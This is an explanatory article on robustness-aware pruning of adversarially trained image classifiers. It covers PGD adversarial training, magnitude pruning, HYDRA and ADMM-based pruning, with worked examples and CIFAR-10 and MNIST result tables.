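# Robustness-Aware Pruning of Adversarially Trained Networks

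## Adversarial training, pruning and why they pull against each other

Robustness-aware pruning is a family of methods for shrinking a neural network that classifies images while preserving its resistance to adversarial examples, which are images an attacker has altered slightly to make the network misclassify them. It combines two older techniques, adversarial training and pruning. Adversarial training builds the resistance by attacking the network throughout training, and it works best when the network is large. Pruning deletes parts of a trained network so that it needs less memory and energy. In their survey *Adversarial pruning*, Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2025) counted 26 methods for producing networks that are both pruned and robust. The earliest methods used existing pruning rules to choose what to delete, while many later ones take the loss under attack into account.

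### Adversarial examples

The best-known adversarial example starts as a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, a network trained on more than a million labelled photographs from ImageNet, classified it as a panda with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added a faint pattern of noise, and the same network classified the result as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, according to *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the picture. A person can't see the difference between the two images, and no value changed by more than 0.007 on the network's input scale, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

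Such tiny changes matter because there are so many of them. A unit in the network adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight. If the unit has n inputs with weights of average size m, an attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction that raises the sum increases it by εmn. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. With ε at 0.007 and weights averaging 0.01 (an invented but plausible size), the sum shifts by about 10.5, easily enough to outweigh the panda's own contribution to the sum.

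The perturbation budget ε is the largest change that the attacker may make to each pixel value. Researchers usually set it to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) and SVHN (photographed house numbers), and to 4/255 for ImageNet.

### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form. Write θ for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for the attacker's change and L for the loss, which is high when the network is wrong. Over n training images the problem is

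$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\ x_i+\delta_i,\ y_i)$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted change to each input that most increases the loss at the network's current weights. The robust loss is the average of these maxima. The outer minimum is the training, which looks for weights that keep the robust loss low.

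Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). One step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives the direction, up or down, in which changing each pixel value increases the loss. PGD moves every value by the step size α in that direction. The projection Π then returns any value that has left the budget to the nearest allowed value. For example, with a budget of 8, a pixel value of 100 on the scale from 0 to 255 may range from 92 to 108. Suppose the step size is 2, the attack starts at a random point in that range, say 105, and the gradient stays positive. The first step gives 107. The second would give 109, so the projection returns it to 108. PGD does this to all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10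 image at once.

Mądry and colleagues took seven such steps for each CIFAR-10 image, then updated the weights by ordinary gradient descent on the altered images. Each step requires a forward and backward pass through the network, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual. By Danskin's theorem, a gradient taken at the true inner maximum is a valid direction for the outer problem. The theorem's conditions fail here because the networks aren't differentiable everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the robust loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

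*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) proposed a common variant, TRADES, which adds a weighted penalty to the loss on the clean image. The penalty is the largest difference an attacker can create between the network's predictions on the clean and altered images. Increasing its weight from 1 to 5 in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 raised robust accuracy from 44.7% to 50.6% (20-step PGD, budget 0.031) but lowered clean accuracy from 87.0% to 81.7%.

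Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a named attack with a stated budget. In the revised version of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), a wide residual network with ordinary training reaches 95.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 3.5% robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255. With adversarial training, the same network reaches 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy.

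Robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it, because a stronger attack may find errors that a weaker one missed. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks that need no tuning into a package called AutoAttack. Two are forms of PGD that adjust their own step size, a third looks for the smallest change that changes the predicted label, and the fourth searches at random without using gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail on it. AutoAttack is stricter than PGD, so robust accuracies measured with the two are not comparable.

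### Pruning

One reason to prune a network is to save energy. Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, noted that on chips of the time, fetching a 32-bit number from main memory took 640 picojoules, while multiplying two such numbers took 3.7. A network with a billion connections, running twenty times a second, would draw 12.8 watts for memory access alone.

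For a network with p weights, written θ, a pruning mask m is a list of p entries, each 0 to remove a weight or 1 to keep it. The pruned network uses θ ⊙ m, which multiplies each weight by its entry in the mask. Sparsity, s, is the fraction of weights removed, so the mask may contain at most k = p(1 − s) ones, rounded down. For example, a network of ten million weights at 99% sparsity keeps 100,000. Ordinary pruning looks for the mask with at most k ones that gives the lowest loss on clean images.

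Han and colleagues pruned networks in a sequence that most of the field still follows: pretrain, prune, fine-tune. They first trained the dense (unpruned) model in full. They then deleted every weight whose absolute value fell below a threshold, a rule now called magnitude pruning, and trained the remaining weights further from their existing values. With this fine-tuning, the network could keep only about a tenth of its connections without losing accuracy, whereas without it accuracy began to drop when about a third remained. On ImageNet, they cut AlexNet, an early image classifier, from 61 million weights to 6.7 million, and its error rate stayed at 42.8%. To produce a robust network, researchers usually use adversarial training in the first and last stages. Some methods instead prune during training or before the main training starts.

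Unstructured pruning removes individual weights anywhere in the network, while structured pruning removes regular blocks, most often whole filters, the small grids of weights that a convolutional layer slides across its input. A layer with 512 filters, each covering 512 input channels with a 3-by-3 grid, has about 2.36 million weights. An unstructured method can delete any of them individually, while a structured method deletes a whole filter of 4,608 weights at a time. This also removes the channel that the filter produced, so the next layer loses the weights applied to that channel. The result is a smaller but otherwise ordinary network, which helps it run faster on real hardware.

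### The robust pruning problem

Putting the mask inside the robust loss gives the problem that the methods in this field try to solve. Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, stated it with the pretrained weights θ held fixed:

$$\min_{m\in\{0,1\}^p,\ \|m\|_0\le k}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta\odot m,\ x_i+\delta_i,\ y_i)$$

The term ‖m‖₀ counts the ones in the mask. The objective is to find the mask that keeps at most k weights and gives the network the lowest average worst-case loss. The attack is against the masked network, so each new mask requires a new attack on every image. The formula also evaluates a mask before fine-tuning, although the user cares about the network after it. A mask that looks slightly worse before fine-tuning could recover better.

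Choosing which weights to keep is a combinatorial problem. A small layer of 1,000 weights has more than 10¹³⁹ possible masks that keep exactly 100 of them, and real networks have millions of weights. Testing the weights one by one does not solve this, because they interact. If two weights carry the same signal, deleting either one barely changes the loss, but deleting both ruins the prediction.

Gradient descent, which trains the rest of the network, does not apply directly either, because it changes numbers a little at a time and a mask entry can only be zero or one. If the entry is treated as continuous, the derivative of the loss describes the effect of weakening a weight very slightly, which may be a poor guide to the effect of removing it. Giving each weight a score and keeping the top k has a related problem. A small change in the scores usually leaves the top k the same, so the gradient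 is zero, and when two weights do swap places, the loss jumps. Piras and colleagues group the workarounds into a few kinds: optimizing a continuous stand-in for the mask, relaxing the limit on kept weights, shrinking weights with a penalty during training, or using a simple rule such as magnitude.

### The conflict over capacity

A network's capacity is, loosely, how complicated a function it can represent, and it grows with the number of weights. Mądry and colleagues argued that robustness requires more capacity. They illustrated this with two groups of points that a straight line can separate. They then drew a square around each point to represent all the images an attacker could reach from it. The line cuts through some of these squares, so separating the two groups of squares requires a much more complicated boundary. Pruning removes capacity that the network needs to represent such a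 boundary.

Their experiments are consistent with this. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, small networks that could learn the task well on clean images predicted one fixed class when trained against PGD. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with residual networks of different widths, where width 16 is the standard ResNet-18. The robust figures are for PGD at 8/255.

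| Width | Ordinary training: clean accuracy | Adversarial training: clean accuracy | Adversarial training: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.2% | 57.2% | 34.4% |
| 2 | 87.1% | 71.2% | 42.5% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 77.4% | 45.0% |
| 8 | 93.1% | 77.3% | 47.3% |
| 16 | 94.8% | 82.7% | 49.3% |

Going from the widest network to the narrowest lowers clean accuracy by about 11 points under ordinary training. Under adversarial training, it lowers clean accuracy by about 26 points and robust accuracy by about 15. Ye and colleagues chose which stage of training to report using the test set, which slightly inflates all the numbers, but the difference between ordinary and adversarial training is far too large for that to explain.

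The reason for pruning a robust network is that adversarially training a small one from scratch can fail. On MNIST, Ye and colleagues' narrowest network reached 98.3% clean accuracy with ordinary training but only 11.35% with adversarial training, which equals the share of test images showing the digit 1. They tried seven ways of initializing it, ten times each, and almost every run got stuck. They then adversarially trained a network four times as wide and removed filters until it had the same shape as the narrow one. The pruned network had 96.2% clean accuracy and 89.4% robust accuracy (PGD, budget 0.3), so a robust network of that size was possible even though training from scratch had failed to produce it. They suggested that surplus weights help training avoid getting stuck and are less necessary afterwards.

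Pruning can therefore help, but the CIFAR-10 results show that the benefit is limited. Pruning the width-16 network to width 1 gave 64.2% clean and 38.0% robust accuracy under the same PGD attack. This is better than training the narrow network directly, but robust accuracy is still 11 points lower than in the unpruned network.

Later work supports the link between size and robustness, with some qualifications. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, noted that the best models on the public CIFAR-10 ranking were often very large, but that extra computation helps adversarial training less than it helps ordinary training. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), a network a third the size of the previous record holder slightly outscored it under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 for the same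 training compute, so some large robust networks are evidently larger than they need to be.

The other sign of conflict is in the weights. Ye and colleagues plotted histograms of the weights in full, half and quarter-size versions of VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, trained on CIFAR images. At each size, the adversarially trained network had fewer weights at or near zero than the ordinary one. They concluded that robust networks seem harder to prune, and that pruning first and then training adversarially would not work. With fewer tiny weights to delete, magnitude pruning reaches larger ones sooner.

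It is unclear how general this is. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that, for logistic regression, adversarial training resembles a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which normally pushes weights towards zero. The penalty fades once the classifier is confident, so the comparison with deep networks is loose. But Mądry's team also describe a robust MNIST network in the revised *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* whose weights beyond the first layer tend to be sparser. The VGG-16 histograms cover only one architecture, and a shortage of small weights is an obstacle mainly for methods that treat small weights as unimportant.

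## Why the smallest weights are not always the right ones to remove

Magnitude pruning ranks weights by absolute value, either across the whole network or within each layer. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (2020) lists both versions as baselines for newer methods. Neither version uses images, labels or attacks to rank the weights.

One way to justify removing the smallest weights is with a Taylor expansion. At the end of training, the gradient of the loss is close to zero, so deleting a weight wᵢ on its own changes the loss by roughly ½hᵢwᵢ², where hᵢ is the curvature of the loss along that weight. If every weight had the same curvature, deleting the smallest would always change the loss least. But curvatures differ, and researchers doubted the rule long before anyone pruned a robust network. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) recounts that Yann LeCun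 and colleagues proposed ranking weights by the curvature times the squared weight, and that this worked better than ranking by size alone.

### First uses on robust networks

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness of Pruned Neural Networks*, were probably the first to combine magnitude pruning with adversarial training. Their dense MNIST model, a small convolutional network, had 92.5% robust accuracy (40-step PGD, budget 0.3). It still had 92.0% at 85% sparsity and 90.6% at 94%. As they pruned further, robust accuracy began to fall before clean accuracy did. The order was different on CIFAR-10. A wide residual network matched its dense version at 70% sparsity, with 47.3% robust accuracy against 47.1% (PGD, 8/255), and its clean accuracy dropped first, between 80% and 94% sparsity.

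A more systematic study followed a year later. Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks*, pruned adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks in 40 small steps, with five epochs of fine-tuning after each. They wanted to know whether the fine-tuning had to be adversarial too, since it costs much more than ordinary training. These are the robust accuracies for VGG-16 under 10-step PGD at 8/255, where the dense model had 43.3%:

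| Sparsity | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on clean images | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40.0% | 31.8% | 41.4% |
| 75% | 28.4% | 32.9% | 40.8% |
| 90% | 10.0% | 22.9% | 39.8% |

Without fine-tuning, the network at 90% sparsity performed at chance level. Fine-tuning on clean images raised its clean accuracy to 86.1%, above the dense model's 81.6%, but cut its robustness by about half. Adversarial fine-tuning kept robust accuracy within 3.5 points of the dense model's and gave a clean accuracy of 78.4%.

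The robust loss only indirectly influenced which weights this procedure removed. Each round of adversarial fine-tuning changed the sizes of the weights, and the next round of pruning ranked the weights by their new sizes. When researchers prune in a single step, the robust loss influences the choice only through its effect on the weights during the original training.

### A linear classifier under attack

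In a linear classifier, we can calculate exactly how useful each weight is under attack. The label y is +1 or −1, and the classifier predicts the sign of w·x, the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its weight. The margin y(w·x) is positive when the prediction is correct, and a larger margin means a lower loss.

As with the single unit in the panda example, the attacker does the most damage by moving every input by the full ε in the harmful direction. On input i this costs the classifier ε|wᵢ| whatever the image is, so the worst-case margin is

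$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)\;=\;y(w\cdot x)-\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|\;=\;\sum_i |w_i|\,\big(y\,x_i\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_i)-\epsilon\big)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues found that the penalty in logistic regression is the sum of absolute weights. This penalty can be severe. In their classifier for distinguishing handwritten 3s from 7s, an attack with a budget of 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

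In the last form of the equation, the bracket is the evidence that input i supplies for the correct label, minus the budget. The size of the weight multiplies this difference. A large weight on weak evidence can therefore contribute very little under attack, because it amplifies the attacker's change almost as much as it amplifies the evidence.

A hypothetical classifier has three weights, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, and a budget of 0.3. The averages of yxᵢ for the three inputs are 0.35, 0.9 and 0.6.

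| Weight | Average evidence | Contribution to clean margin | Cost of the attack | Contribution to robust margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Total | | 1.37 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

One weight has to go. Magnitude pruning deletes the 0.5 weight. Pruning by the clean margin gives the same answer, since deleting it leaves a clean margin of 1.07, while deleting the 1.0 weight leaves 1.02. Under attack the order reverses. Without the 0.5 weight the robust margin falls to 0.53, but without the 1.0 weight it falls only to 0.63. The robust loss therefore favours deleting the largest weight in the classifier. (A real loss depends on the margin of every image and not just on the average, so this is exact only if the images are all alike.)

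Which weight to delete depends on the attack budget ε. Below ε = 0.1, deleting the 0.5 weight leaves the larger robust margin, so the ordinary rule of removing the smallest weight is correct. Above ε = 0.35, deleting the 1.0 weight makes the classifier more robust than it was before pruning. At ε = 0.4, for example, it raises the robust margin from 0.45 to 0.50.

Adversarial training already removes some of these harmful weights, because it pushes a weight towards zero when the evidence for it is weaker than the attack budget. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) showed that linear regression trained against attacks of this type has a sparse solution. But the weights that remain after training can still differ in how much evidence supports them, and magnitude pruning does not account for that difference.

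### What fails to carry over to deep networks

In the linear classifier, deleting one weight leaves the attack on the other inputs unchanged, so each weight has a fixed value and these values can be summed. This does not hold in a deep network, where every pixel reaches the output through many weights in several layers. Deleting one weight can alter the attacker's best perturbation of every pixel, and therefore the value of all the other weights.

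The penalty ε|wᵢ| also overstates the damage. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that with more than two classes, an attacker usually can't find a single change that lines up with the weights of every class at once, and the overestimate is worse with several layers. They successfully trained a network on MNIST against attacks with a budget of 0.25. When they instead penalized the absolute weights of its first layer, a coefficient of 0.0025 was already too strong, and the training error stayed above 5%. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem between layers. Multiplying the worst-case sensitivities of consecutive layers gives an overly pessimistic bound because it assumes that the layers' most sensitive directions line up perfectly and ignores the nonlinearity between layers.

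A third difficulty is that the size of a weight has no fixed meaning in a deep network. Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. If all the weights coming into such a unit are multiplied by ten and all those going out are divided by ten, the network computes the same function, but magnitude pruning may delete different weights. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) reports that after random rescaling of a trained network, magnitude pruning chose a different mask and test accuracy dropped sharply. Ordinary training doesn't rescale units at random, so this failure is hardly typical. Still, the linear example if anything favors magnitude pruning, because the size of a weight has a definite meaning there.

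A large weight may matter less under attack than a smaller one. Only experiments can show how often this happens in a real network and how much robust accuracy the network loses when the smallest weights are removed.

### The cost on CIFAR-10

The most useful measurements come from *HYDRA* (2020), in which Sehwag and colleagues used magnitude pruning as the baseline for their own method. They pruned an adversarially trained VGG-16 in one step, removed the same fraction of every layer, and then fine-tuned it adversarially. The dense model had 51.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts at 8/255. After magnitude pruning it had 47.7% at 90% sparsity, 45.2% at 95% and 34.1% at 99%. (The dense model is better than the one from 2019 even though the attack is stronger, mainly because its training used 500,000 extra images.)

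The same rule does far less damage to a normally trained network. At 99% sparsity, the clean accuracy of a normally trained VGG-16 fell from 95.1% to 86.1%, a loss of 9 points. The robust network lost 17.8 points of robust accuracy, about a third of its original value, and its clean accuracy fell from 82.7% to 63.2%.

The choice of weights explains only part of this. A network with 1% of its weights has little capacity left for robustness, and sparsity alone evidently harms adversarially trained networks more than ordinary ones. Sehwag and colleagues also trained small VGG-style networks that were sparse from the start, which avoided any choice among trained weights. At 75% sparsity, adversarially trained networks kept 74% of their dense version's robust accuracy (budget 8/255), whereas ordinary networks kept 92% of their clean accuracy.

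Isolating the effect of which weights are removed requires comparing two masks of the same size on the same network. HYDRA, which learns the mask from the robust loss, reached 41.7% robust accuracy at 99% sparsity under the same PGD attack, so at least 7.6 of the 17.8 points lost were avoidable. At 90% sparsity, the two masks differed by only 1.8 points.

### Which weights a robust objective keeps

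Sehwag and colleagues plotted histograms of the weights that each method kept at 99% sparsity, before any fine-tuning. Magnitude pruning kept only the large positive and large negative weights. HYDRA also removed most of the weights very close to zero, but it removed some large weights too, and in their place kept smaller ones that magnitude pruning had removed.

The evidence is stronger for the deleted large weights than for the deleted tiny ones. HYDRA gives each weight an initial score proportional to its size, so its first mask is the same as the magnitude mask. Tiny weights therefore start at the bottom of the ranking, and some may have stayed there only because 20 epochs of training didn't raise their scores enough. The deleted large weights started at the top, so the robust loss must have moved them down the ranking. This is what we would expect from the linear example, although the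 histograms can't show whether these weights carried weak evidence or were redundant for some other reason.

Later histograms weaken the claim that robust networks need weights of any particular size. *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning* (2024) introduced HARP, which learns the layer budgets together with the mask, and compared the weights of pruned VGG-16 networks layer by layer. In every layer but the first and last, the HARP network had mostly smaller weights than the HYDRA network. The paper takes this as a sign that weights close to zero are good for pruned robust networks. That seems a bit strong, since HARP's better results could also come from its different distribution of weights across layers. But the comparison does count against the idea that small weights are useless.

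### The case for magnitude pruning

Magnitude pruning takes almost no computation because it only sorts the weights once, while any method that uses the robust loss has to run attacks on training images, often for many epochs. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* notes that magnitude pruning has also proved competitive with more complicated methods in ordinary pruning.

There may be little left to improve at moderate sparsity. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) removed between 20% and 80% of the weights of a small adversarially trained network on MNIST. Its robust accuracy stayed between 89.6% and 92.3%, compared with 91.2% for the dense model (PGD, budget 0.3). Repeated runs of the same experiment varied by about as much. MNIST is an easy dataset, but the CIFAR-10 results at 50% and 70% sparsity also suggest little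 room for improvement.

Piras and colleagues found that papers proposing complicated pruning criteria rarely compare them with a simple one, so they tested magnitude pruning themselves. On CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, under AutoAttack at 8/255, it gave 35.5% robust accuracy at 90% sparsity, 32.5% at 95% and 27.5% at 99%. The accuracy at 99% sparsity was higher than that of three of the ten published methods tested in the same setting, although they had trouble reproducing the original results for two of those three. Using an easily computed formula to set how many weights each layer keeps raised it to 33.1%, higher than five of the ten.

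Plain magnitude pruning did worse in the benchmark at 90% sparsity, where it beat only two of the ten methods. The dense VGG-16 networks scored between 40.3% and 45.1%, so magnitude pruning probably lost at least five points at that sparsity, more than in either study by Sehwag's group. The claim that magnitude pruning is good enough is safest below about 80% sparsity.

Weight size can be a useful criterion even at 99% sparsity, depending on how the pruning is done. FlyingBird, one of the two best methods in the benchmark, repeatedly deletes the smallest weights during adversarial training and restores deleted weights where the gradient is largest. With VGG-16 at 99% sparsity, it reached 40.5% accuracy under the same AutoAttack test, 13 points more than magnitude pruning alone.

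## Pruning as constrained optimization with ADMM

Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weights after training. The loss would have more influence on which weights are removed if training continued under pressure to become sparse, because the less important weights would shrink while the others kept their size. Ye and colleagues built their 2019 pruning method on this idea. They minimized the robust loss subject to a limit on the number of nonzero weights, and solved this constrained optimization problem approximately with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). ADMM dates from the 1970s, and Boyd, Parikh and colleagues collected its theory in *Distributed Optimization and Statistical Learning via the Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers* (2011).

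### How ADMM splits the problem

Let F(θ) be the loss and S the set of weight vectors with at most k nonzero entries. Gradient descent can lower F if we ignore S. It is also easy to move a given vector into S if we ignore F, by keeping the k entries with the largest absolute values and setting the others to zero. Zeroing an entry v adds v² to the squared distance from the original vector, so this gives the closest point in S. This operation is the projection onto S, written Π.

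Projecting after every gradient step is the obvious way to combine the two, but it resets deleted weights to zero each time, so a deleted weight returns only if a single step makes it larger than the smallest surviving weight. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, a pruning method for ordinary networks, note that projected gradient descent can perform poorly on irregular loss functions like those of neural networks.

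ADMM instead uses two copies of the weights. The copy θ handles the loss, the copy z handles the constraint, and an extra condition requires them to agree:

$$\min_{\theta,\,z}\ F(\theta)+g(z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta=z$$

Here g(z) is zero if z lies in S and infinite otherwise. To enforce the agreement, ADMM adds two terms for any gap between the copies. One multiplies the gap by a vector of Lagrange multipliers λ, with one entry per weight, and the other is a quadratic penalty of strength ρ. The result is the augmented Lagrangian:

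$$F(\theta)+g(z)+\lambda^{\top}(\theta-z)+\frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta-z\|_2^2$$

Writing u for λ/ρ and completing the square gives the scaled form, which is easier to work with:

$$F(\theta)+g(z)+\frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta-z+u\|_2^2-\frac{\rho}{2}\|u\|_2^2$$

ADMM then repeats three updates, each of which changes one variable and holds the others fixed:

$$\theta\leftarrow\arg\min_{\theta}\ F(\theta)+\frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta-z+u\|_2^2$$

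$$z\leftarrow\Pi(\theta+u)$$

$$u\leftarrow u+\theta-z$$

The θ update is ordinary training with a quadratic penalty that pulls θ towards z − u. The z update is a projection, which needs only a sort. The u update adds the remaining gap between θ and z to a running total, so the pull on a weight grows for as long as the weight differs from its copy in z.

This running total is the reason for having multipliers. With the quadratic penalty alone, a weight would stop where the pull towards zero balances the loss gradient. It would get close to zero but not reach it unless ρ were infinite. With u in the formula, the pull can still balance the gradient when θ and z are equal.

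### Ordinary pruning in 2018

*A Systematic DNN Weight Pruning Framework using Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers* (Zhang, Ye et al., 2018) applies these updates to the ordinary loss on clean images. It starts from a pretrained network and fixes the number of weights that each layer can keep. Each θ update runs stochastic gradient descent from the previous round's weights. On AlexNet, each update took about a tenth as many iterations as the original training, so ten rounds of ADMM took roughly as much compute as training the network once.

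The ADMM iterations stopped when θ and z were nearly equal and z had almost stopped changing. The unwanted weights were then tiny but not exactly zero, so the last step was to remove the smallest-magnitude weights in each layer and do a single round of retraining.

ADMM pruning cut the number of weights in LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, by a factor of 71.2 with no loss of accuracy on MNIST. It cut the number in AlexNet by a factor of 21 with no loss of accuracy on ImageNet, compared with the factor of 9 that Han and colleagues had reached. The AlexNet result took 40 rounds, while 10 rounds gave a factor of 15.

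### Putting the attack into the training step

Ye's group, which shared two members with Zhang's, replaced the clean loss with the robust loss. Only the θ update changes:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(\theta,\ x_i+\delta_i,\ y_i)\;+\;\frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta-z+u\|_2^2$$

For each batch of images, the method computes the usual adversarial training gradient and adds ρ(θ − z + u) to it. The projection and the u update don't involve images, so they take almost no compute. For filter pruning, the projection sums the squared entries of θ + u within each filter and keeps the filters with the largest sums.

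The attack here is against θ, which still has all its weights for most of the process, whereas in Sehwag and colleagues' formulation of robust pruning it is against the masked network. The two agree only once θ is close to z, so in the early rounds the robust loss is computed on a larger network than the one the user will get.

Ye and colleagues mix the scaled and unscaled forms of ADMM in their published formulas. Their θ update uses the scaled u, but they update u by adding ρ(θ − z), which is the correct rule for the unscaled λ. With their ρ = 0.001, following both formulas literally would make u accumulate a thousand times too slowly. The updates above use the scaled form consistently.

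### A worked example with four weights

Suppose a trained network has weights (0.9, −0.5, 0.4, 0.1), we want to keep two of them, and u starts at zero. The projection gives z = (0.9, −0.5, 0, 0), and u becomes the weights minus z, which is (0, 0, 0.4, 0.1). The next training step therefore pulls the weights towards z − u = (0.9, −0.5, −0.4, −0.1). The target for the 0.4 weight is now −0.4 instead of 0, so the pull on it is twice as strong as it would be without u.

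So far this is magnitude pruning, since we haven't used the loss. Now suppose that changing a weight from its trained value raises the robust loss by half the loss's curvature in that weight times the square of the change. Let the curvature be 9 for the 0.4 weight and 1 for the other three. Deleting the 0.4 weight would then raise the loss by 0.72, and deleting the −0.5 weight by only 0.125. The best pair to keep is 0.9 and 0.4, which magnitude pruning would not select.

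With a quadratic loss, the θ update is a weighted average of the trained value θ₀ and the target:

$$\theta=\frac{h\,\theta_0+\rho\,(z-u)}{h+\rho}$$

where h is the curvature. If ρ is 2, the 0.4 weight moves only to (3.6 − 0.8)/11, or about 0.25, because the loss holds it back. The projection ranks the weights by θ + u, and u is still 0.4 for this weight, so it scores 0.65 and overtakes the −0.5 weight.

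| Round | θ after training | θ + u | Weights kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.90, −0.50, 0.40, 0.10) | (0.90, −0.50, 0.40, 0.10) | 0.9 and −0.5 |
| 2 | (0.90, −0.50, 0.25, −0.03) | (0.90, −0.50, 0.65, 0.07) | 0.9 and 0.4 |
| 3 | (0.90, 0.17, 0.45, −0.01) | (0.90, −0.33, 0.45, 0.06) | 0.9 and 0.4 |

From round 3 on, the pull acts on the −0.5 weight, which shrinks to zero because removing it raises the loss only slightly. The mask doesn't change again, and the weights settle at (0.9, 0, 0.4, 0).

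This good outcome depends on ρ. If ρ is 20, the pull outweighs the loss in round 2. The 0.4 weight drops to −0.15, scores 0.25 and never returns to the kept set, so ADMM settles on the original magnitude mask. If ρ is 1, the −0.5 weight and the 0.4 weight replace each other in every round, and ADMM never converges. A cut by magnitude would then keep one or the other depending on when training stopped.

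### The missing convergence guarantee

ADMM has strong guarantees for convex problems, but this problem isn't convex. The set S is not convex because (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have one nonzero entry, while their midpoint has two. According to cvx-learning's *Nonconvex Problem*, a page of study notes on optimization, ADMM need not converge in this setting, and even if it does, the result need not be optimal. The loss of a deep network is not convex either. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that they could not prove their θ update finds the best weights, and Ye's team claimed only that ADMM could reach a local optimum if ρ is well chosen.

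Lee and colleagues come closer to a guarantee. They prove that if their version of ADMM converges, the limit is a stationary point in the sense that the loss gradient is zero for every surviving weight and, for every deleted weight, has magnitude at most δ times that of the smallest surviving weight. The constant δ, which plays the role of ρ, must be large compared with the curvature of the loss.

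This condition is weak, and it becomes weaker as δ grows. In the example with ρ = 20, the wrong mask easily satisfies it, because the loss gradient on the deleted 0.4 weight is 3.6 and the limit is 20 × 0.5 = 10. A proof of convergence may therefore provide very little evidence about whether the mask is good.

The proof also assumes a smooth loss, as Danskin's theorem does, so neither strictly applies to these networks. The robust loss adds more kinks wherever a small change in the weights alters which attack is strongest.

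Later convergence results concern easier problems. *3BASiL* (2026), a method for compressing language models, proves convergence if ρ grows fast enough, and cites an earlier proof by Meng and colleagues for pruning one layer at a time. In that setting each layer only has to reproduce its original output, with no attack and no interaction between layers. For whole networks, the evidence of convergence is mostly empirical. *Structured Channel Network Pruning with Bi-Sparse Matrix Factorization* (2026) plots the objective for four networks trained on clean images, which in each case falls quickly and then levels off.

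A single ρ for the whole network would probably be too strong for some layers and too weak for others. *PruneX* (2025), which describes a system for pruning during distributed training, reports that fully connected and convolutional layers converge at different speeds, so the system adjusts ρ separately in each layer.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Ye and colleagues set ρ to 0.001, ran 30 rounds, and pruned the same proportion of every layer. Their main results are for filter pruning of ResNet-18, whose full width they call size 16. Halving the width leaves roughly a quarter of the weights, because each layer has half as many filters and each filter covers half as many channels. Size 1 keeps about 0.4% of the full network's weights.

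As a baseline, they also pruned the adversarially trained network in one step, without ADMM, and then retrained it. The table gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy under 10-step PGD at 8/255.

| Size after pruning | ADMM | One-step pruning and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (dense) | 82.71% / 49.31% | 82.71% / 49.31% |
| 8 | 81.83% / 48.00% | 80.79% / 46.40% |
| 4 | 78.85% / 47.19% | 78.59% / 46.17% |
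| 2 | 71.80% / 42.86% | 69.47% / 42.14% |
| 1 | 64.17% / 37.99% | 60.26% / 36.18% |

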